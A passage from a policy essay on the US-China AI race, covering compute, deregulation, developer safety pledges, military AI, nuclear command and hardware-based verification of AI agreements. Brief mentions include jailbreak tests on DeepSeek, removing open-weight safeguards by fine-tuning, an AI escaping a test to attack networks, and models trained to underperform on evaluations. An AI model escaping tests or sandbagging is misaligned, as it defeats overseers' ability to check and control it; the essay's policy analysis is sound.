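Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's. Slowing down would not take those chips away, and as AI does more of the research, they would help the United States catch up faster if it had to. This advantage is more durable than a lead of a few months in model quality, but it could shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. The nine-to-one ratio is also higher than the roughly five-to-one ratio Epoch AI found in May 2025.

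Most safety rules would delay American developers much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by 1 or 2 percent. If that meant 2 percent less progress, American developers would lose about a week a year. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be 25 times too low for them to lose six months in a single year.

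If the United States slowed down, China might slow too, because Chinese developers learn from American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests, as speculation, that coordination among American companies could also hold back foreign open models, preserving the American lead. This would work only as long as Chinese companies depended on copying American models.

Anthropic wants both a longer lead and a slower pace. It argues that democracies must stay ahead and that computing power is the most important ingredient in AI, so it supports strict controls on chips. In Armstrong's model, this would mean increasing the lead, D, and then giving up some of it to slow down. The plan fails if the controls raise Chinese enmity faster than they lengthen the lead. It also fails if China rejects any slowdown that keeps it in second place, as Salib (2026) predicts in *How to Make an AI Deal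 With China*.

### China as an argument against rules

American politicians and companies have often cited China when opposing regulation. In January 2025 Trump cancelled a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In his July AI plan, *Winning the Race*, he promised to remove regulatory barriers, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

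The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the result *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In his account, governments give up safety rules in return for three things that they will not get:

- **A lasting lead.** Rivals catch up within months, while the missing rules may stay missing for years.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law will hold them responsible for.
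- **More security.** Weak safeguards make it easier for enemies to misuse the technology.

The first point is the best supported, since Chinese models have stayed less than a year behind American ones. The second depends on the rule, because a good testing standard and a badly drafted liability law can have opposite effects. Abiri's case that fear of China causes the deregulation is also weaker. The Trump administration has removed rules in many industries where China is not a serious competitor, and it would probably have opposed AI regulation anyway.

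Fear of China has not stopped all regulation. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law soon after.

### What developers and regulators have done

Several American developers have made their safety promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had attached a similar condition to its own commitments two months earlier. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient.

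Anthropic's case is especially close to Armstrong's model. In 2023 it promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, saw no point in stopping alone while competitors went "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The November delay suggests that this was more than an excuse. These policies refer to competitors in general, and most of the companies that could overtake Anthropic or OpenAI are American.

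Chinese models have weaker safeguards by some measures. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested several models with a common method of bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

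The race with the United States is harder to blame for DeepSeek's weak safeguards. In a Cisco test in early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, also let 96 percent through. DeepSeek was a small company with few safety staff, and publishing a model's weights weakens safeguards in any country. Competition still plays a part, since Chinese companies give their models away partly to win users from American companies.

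China's government regulates AI more heavily than Washington does in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Many of these questions concern politics, and the rules apply to services in China rather than to model weights downloaded abroad, so a model that passes the Chinese test can still help a foreign hacker.

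Beijing has done less about the risk of losing control of AI. A government-backed safety framework named this risk in September 2025, but the framework is voluntary. The legislature also dropped a general AI law from its plan that year. Still, Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones while obeying China's existing AI rules, which is evidence against the claim that any country that regulates AI will lose the race. Both governments seem to keep the rules they care about most and treat the rest as harmful to competitiveness.

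### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the US and China are not in a race to superintelligence. In a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat.

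Technology companies have promoted the idea that the US is in an AI race it must win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the same belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win.

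Chinese policy offers some support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on the use of AI, aiming for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. Chinese companies also publish their best models, which a country racing for a decisive secret advantage would be unlikely to allow. Washington's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China suggests that even American leaders do not always act as if they were in such a race.

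There is also evidence against his view. Since 2017 China has officially aimed to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said his company aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke of building superintelligence in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. China is clearly competing in AI, but it is much less clear that its government expects one winner to take everything or has reorganized its economy to be that winner.

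A country that wrongly believes it is in a race can start one. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than it had feared, but the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, too, a country that expects its rival to race will race as well. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the United States has more time for safety than its leaders think, and could lose that time by convincing Beijing that the race is real.

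### Automated weapons and nuclear command

The pressure to cut safety also appears in weapons. A drone that waits for a person to approve each shot reacts more slowly, and it becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Ukraine and Russia have both responded to jamming with drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight.

American policy has never banned autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a review by senior officials for some designs. In 2023 the Pentagon said it would field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, but it missed that target. In January 2026 it went further, stating in an AI strategy that it had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Few official documents state the logic of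 a race to the bottom so openly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons soon followed.

Beijing has been ambiguous about autonomous weapons. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Armies have their own reason for caution, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers. Many of the Chinese specialists whose articles Sam Bresnick reviewed had such doubts about military AI. This concern restrains armies more in peacetime than in a war they are losing.

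Leaders have been more careful with nuclear command. Besides the understanding between Biden and Xi, the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and warn that people may trust an AI's advice too much even if they make the final decision. An AI system that helps interpret warnings could repeat the biases in its training data, or an enemy could manipulate it.

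The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, shows that automation does not always come from recklessness. Leaders could switch on this partly automatic system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the high command failed, a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a sudden American strike, but the system may also have made leaders less likely to fire on a doubtful warning, since they knew that somebody could still retaliate after they were dead.

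A country that gives machines too much control over its nuclear weapons may be the first to suffer, because a false alarm that led to a launch would bring retaliation against its own cities. A careless AI developer, by contrast, can hope that disaster will never happen or would have happened anyway. This may be why governments promise more about nuclear command than about AI models.

### High-risk biology

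The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of a hidden race that damaged safety. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who became one of its leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were doing the same. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started production without replacing it.

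Rivalry was probably not the only cause, since Soviet factories had many accidents. But secrecy made the danger worse. Officials blamed contaminated meat, so people living nearby did not find out what had happened and other laboratories could not learn from the mistake.

Both governments have restricted some dangerous civilian research in biology. In 2014 the United States stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 under a new review process. In May 2025, while he was removing rules for AI, Trump ordered another halt until stricter rules were ready and ended American funding for such work in China. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and it adopted a biosecurity law that took effect in 2021.

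In the RAND model's terms, the prize for coming first in this research is small and the shared harm is large. Covid-19 also made the danger easy to imagine, and no AI accident has yet done the same for AI. The prize is much larger in drugs, crops and industrial biotechnology. In April 2025, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that China was moving ahead in these fields and asked for at least $15 billion over five years and simpler rules for familiar products. Simpler approval of a familiar crop would not necessarily make any laboratory less safe, but companies have used the same argument about competition with China to oppose rules for AI.

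## What else could keep the peace if the lead disappears?

If China drew level with the United States in technology, both countries would still have strong reasons to avoid a war. Each could still destroy the other's cities, and a Chinese invasion fleet would still have to cross the Taiwan Strait. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, argue that restraints like these could let power shift from one country to the other without a great war. They give four main reasons:

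- Nuclear weapons would make a war between great powers ruinous for both sides.
- Present military technology favours defenders, so leaders cannot count on a quick victory.
- Smaller countries have more freedom than in the past to stay out of a great power's camp.
- New technology spreads fast, which makes it hard for one country to keep a decisive breakthrough to itself.

Britain's acceptance of American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere is a closer precedent for a peaceful shift in power than the end of the Cold War, which has been cited as one. The distribution of power did change then without a war between the superpowers, but the Soviet Union lost its position by falling apart, and no rising rival overtook it.

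The most realistic outcome, according to He and colleagues, is "peaceful coexistence", in which the two powers compete for influence but do not fight each other. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used the phrase for relations with the West. At the Bandung Conference of 1955, Asian and African governments gave it a wider meaning that also ruled out attacks on small countries and proxy wars. The superpowers kept to the narrower meaning at best.

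The essay allows for two large exceptions, a war over Taiwan and a breakthrough that one country monopolizes. A monopoly looks unlikely while Chinese AI models stay only months behind American ones. Taiwan is the more serious exception because a war is most likely to start there, and a restraint that fails there does much less to keep the peace.

### Nuclear weapons without superiority

Mutual nuclear vulnerability does not depend on an American lead and might be more secure without one. If American sensors and missile defences could not outpace Chinese countermeasures, Beijing would have less reason to fear a disarming strike.

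Washington could strengthen this restraint by acknowledging that China can retaliate against American cities and promising not to try to remove that ability. American governments have avoided saying so, partly because Japan and other allies might conclude that the United States would not risk its own cities for them. The Golden Dome missile defense program also signals the opposite intention.

Mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack protects the two homelands better than it protects Taiwan. A Chinese leader might believe that no US president would start a nuclear war over the island, while a US president might believe that China would not use a nuclear weapon in response to the sinking of its invasion fleet. If both held these beliefs, they could fight a conventional war, which could turn nuclear if either was wrong. Some researchers also warn that cyber and hypersonic weapons may lower the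 threshold for limited nuclear use.

Treaties do little to contain this danger. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and China has refused to join three-way limits because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump, Xi and the Russian president Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November, in their countries' first three-way talks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026), but the meeting lasted little more than an hour.

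### Is conquest harder than it used to be?

Machine guns and trenches favoured defenders in the First World War, although many European leaders had thought before 1914 that new weapons favoured whoever attacked first. One group of researchers thinks that technology favours the defender today. Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine quickly fits this view, although they do not cite it as evidence.

Ukraine's war at sea is the more useful comparison for Taiwan. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to sink Russian warships and drive much of the Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be a larger target. Most of the weapons that could stop it, such as mines, anti-ship missiles and small drones, do not require a lead in AI.

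These weapons would also help China. American ships coming to Taiwan's aid would face the same kinds of missiles and drones, fired from the Chinese coast. If China landed an army and secured its supply lines, it would become the defender, and the United States would have to attack. Strong defences therefore deter an invasion only if Taiwan has them ready before it begins.

The obstacles to an invasion are less help against a blockade, because China would not need to land troops. Supply ships would have to get past Chinese missiles and mines. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, so it could not hold out for long without those ships.

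A defender's advantage also deters only leaders who recognize it. Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 because he expected a quick victory, and false reports from the PLA could lead Xi to make the same mistake.

### Could Asian countries balance China by themselves?

In 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces and China spent $314 billion, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that He and colleagues cite. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan together spent about $153 billion by the institute's figures, roughly half of China's spending. Adding India raises the total to about three-quarters of China's spending.

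These countries would not need to match China, because stopping an invasion takes less force than carrying one out. But they would have trouble combining their strength. South Korea has to guard against North Korea, and India is unlikely to fight over Taiwan. Japan, South Korea and Australia each have a defence treaty with the United States, but no treaty commits them to defend one another.

He and colleagues are encouraged that most smaller states prefer to stay independent rather than join a great power's camp. This makes it hard for China to assemble a bloc, but also for anyone to assemble a coalition against it. Without the United States, Asian countries could probably make an attack more damaging for China. But they could not replace American nuclear protection unless some built their own nuclear weapons, which would bring the dangers of proliferation.

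The United States would still have forces in Asia if it lost its technological lead. Even if the United States were only China's equal, a coalition that included it would be much stronger than China, as long as the members trusted Washington to fight.

### How China sees American primacy

The Chinese government describes the American lead as a threat to other countries. In February 2023 its foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which has a section accusing Washington of "technological hegemony" for monopolizing advanced technology and suppressing foreign competitors such as Huawei.

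Some of the most combative Chinese remarks come from people who do not speak for the government. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao is the vice-president of a think tank, but the headline presents his remark as a Chinese warning to the United States. He also suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit Washington's ability to turn AI into military power.

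Commentators also alleged that an AI slowdown would be a way to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted from Global Times, quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" and predicted that none would actually slow down. Anthropic postponed its next training run two months later, which counts against this prediction. But Amodei had asked for stricter chip controls along with a slower pace, so Chinese readers had some reason for suspicion.

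Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, the only Chinese official in the article, was more restrained. Guo criticized "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" and called for AI development open to everyone, but did not call the slowdown containment. Some Chinese scholars are hopeful about cooperation on AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University (2026) called its long-term prospects promising.

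China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. The organization would help poorer countries obtain AI and would coordinate national rules. That could win China support from countries that fear dependence on American companies, but it would not limit military AI or slow the race unless Washington took part.

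### What have the two governments agreed?

The clearest joint statement about AI and war dates from November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, has no way to check compliance and sets no limit on how far leaders may rely on an AI system's advice.

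Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, with these results for AI and crisis management:

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | What this requires of either side |
| Washington, September | A regular AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | Which incidents to report, and in how much detail |
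| Shenzhen, November | Possibly "minimum guardrails" for AI | What those guardrails are, and the dispute over chips |

After the Beijing meeting, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced the phrase about strategic stability. The phrase covers relations in general, including trade, so its meaning is much looser than the nuclear one or Ford's. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's use of it as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time.

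Washington produced more concrete steps, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough. The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese version that says "AI".

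The incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped from an American test and attacked Chinese networks. Washington could warn Beijing that the attack was an accident and help stop it. But a government could also blame a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, so the other side would need evidence that the attack was an accident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the two sides did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

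Hotlines have a mixed record because they help only if both sides answer them during a dispute. Washington and Moscow opened one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain their military movements. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary.

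In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue and were still setting up the channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting a week later, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but this claim deserves caution. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

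None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They could reduce the risk of a war caused by misunderstanding, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted a decisive advantage.

### How could they verify an AI agreement?

Satellites could count the missile launchers limited by the agreements of the 1970s, but they cannot detect what a data centre is computing. Inspectors inside the building could find out more, but they might also learn valuable secrets.

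Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose to let the hardware do much of the checking. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, a "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out would pass through that processor. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a maximum amount of computation for training any one model. The system would then work as follows:

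1. The guarantee processors record how much computation their AI chips perform for a training run.
2. They combine their records over encrypted connections.
3. They issue a statement that the run stayed below the limit and sign it with secret keys stored inside the cases.
4. The other government checks the signatures. It learns that the run stayed below the limit, but not the exact amount of computation, the training data or the design of the model.

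If anyone tried to open a case, sensors would erase its key, so the chip could no longer sign statements. The designers could also make tampering destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The same hardware could check other promises, with different blind spots:

| Promise | What the hardware would check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | The amount of computation | A better method that needs less computation |
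| Chips stay where their owner declared them | Their approximate location | Chips without the hardware |
| No model with certain dangerous abilities | The score on an agreed test | A model trained to do badly on the test |
| Civilian models stay out of military systems | Whether a model runs only on approved chips | Misuse on an approved chip |

Misuse is hard to detect because the same computation can serve opposite purposes. A model searching software for flaws does much the same work whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

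The governments could also use the chips to enforce an agreement by having them halt any forbidden training run. Only a software update signed by both countries could change the rule. Chips would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop working if they missed one. This would make cheating harder, but each government would have to accept that its own chips might stop a training run it had ordered. Most governments would probably accept checking long before they accepted enforcement.

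**Evasion.** A government that wanted to cheat could tamper with chips, corrupt the factory that makes them or use chips outside the system. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest guarding against a corrupt factory by taking a random sample of, for example, one finished device in every thousand and examining it in great detail. If the factory slipped n bad devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

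1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Bad devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a plan to corrupt the thousands of chips that a large secret training run needs. But they would probably miss a single corrupted device, which might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system.

Sampling would not help with undeclared chips. Both countries already own huge numbers of AI chips without this hardware, and would have to register those chips or let inspectors monitor them in other ways. Inspectors would also have to monitor every factory that can make advanced chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, hundreds of thousands of chips reached China despite American efforts to stop them, so a register could have large gaps. Inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary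 spying would have to fill some of those gaps.

Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a back door in the hardware. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that American intelligence weakened two encryption standards. They suggest putting two guarantee processors in each case, one designed by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. That might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent, which is small compared with the damage from an uncontrolled race.

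Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and colleagues expect full development to take several years. Early versions could use seals, cameras and security features that some AI chips already have, but they would be easier for a determined state to defeat. If AI progress keeps accelerating, the two governments may have to decide whether to trust an agreement before the best way of checking compliance is ready.

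### Does near-parity make a bargain easier?

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a large lead can prevent an agreement. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. According to one of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. But that treaty mainly restricted other countries, so the superpowers could accept it more easily than limits on themselves.

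Hatz also describes a model of a technology race, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. A small calculation shows how both findings could be right. Let keeping an agreement be worth 1 to each country. If one country breaks it and races, there is a chance r of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise the country wins with probability p, winning is worth W, and losing is worth 0. Breaking the agreement pays if

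p(1 − r)W > 1

Petrie and colleagues report from their own model that an agreement would be stable if cheating gave at most a 75 percent chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe was at least 10 percent, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. These numbers fall almost exactly at the break-even point of the simpler formula. With r = 0.1 and W = 1.5, it gives these results:

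| Situation | Chance of winning (p) | Value of breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A country far ahead leaves openly | 90% | 1.22 |
| One of two equals leaves openly | 50% | 0.68 |
| One of two equals gains a small head start by cheating | 60% | 0.81 |
| One of two equals gains a large head start by cheating | 80% | 1.08 |

A country far ahead has reason to leave an agreement even if no one is cheating, while countries that are nearly equal have reason to stay as long as each can quickly detect cheating by the other. Near-parity therefore makes an agreement easier to sign but increases the need for verification. Faster AI progress would leave less time to detect cheating, because three months of undetected cheating would produce a larger head start.

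The calculation assumes that equal rivals know they are equal. Reed's work on war suggests that uncertainty is greatest near parity, so each government might think it is ahead. Models that companies keep secret make this mistake more likely.

The two countries would also disagree about what to limit, because China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power. A cap on the size of training runs would mainly restrain the United States, which has more chips. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing could see it as another Baruch Plan. A workable deal might have to let China gain some computing power in return for verified limits on how both countries use it. That would be hard to reconcile with American export controls.

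### What middle powers can add

Middle powers are countries with considerable influence but far less strength than the United States or China. Some of them control parts of the chip supply chain that any verification system would have to cover. Inspectors counting new AI chips would need help from the Netherlands, home to ASML, and South Korea, which makes much of their high-speed memory. Taiwan's factories would matter most, but Beijing would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate country.

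Middle powers can also develop ways of checking an agreement before the great powers want one. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests from seismic recordings. Their work helped prepare the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Neutral laboratories could do something similar for AI by testing the sealed cases and guarantee processors, since Washington and Beijing might each distrust a design that only the other had examined.

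Smaller countries have a harder time making the great powers accept limits. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of conferences on military AI, but in February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse the latest declaration. Neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

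Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. That timetable is very ambitious. In 1961, the UN General Assembly backed an Irish proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but governments did not finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. Trump had also rejected global AI rules four days before Guterres spoke.

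Smaller countries have more power over companies that want to sell to them. The European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers when they offer their models in Europe, so both countries' developers can be held to the same rules without either government having to trust the other. But the law exempts systems used only for military purposes, which are the ones most likely to affect a war over Taiwan.
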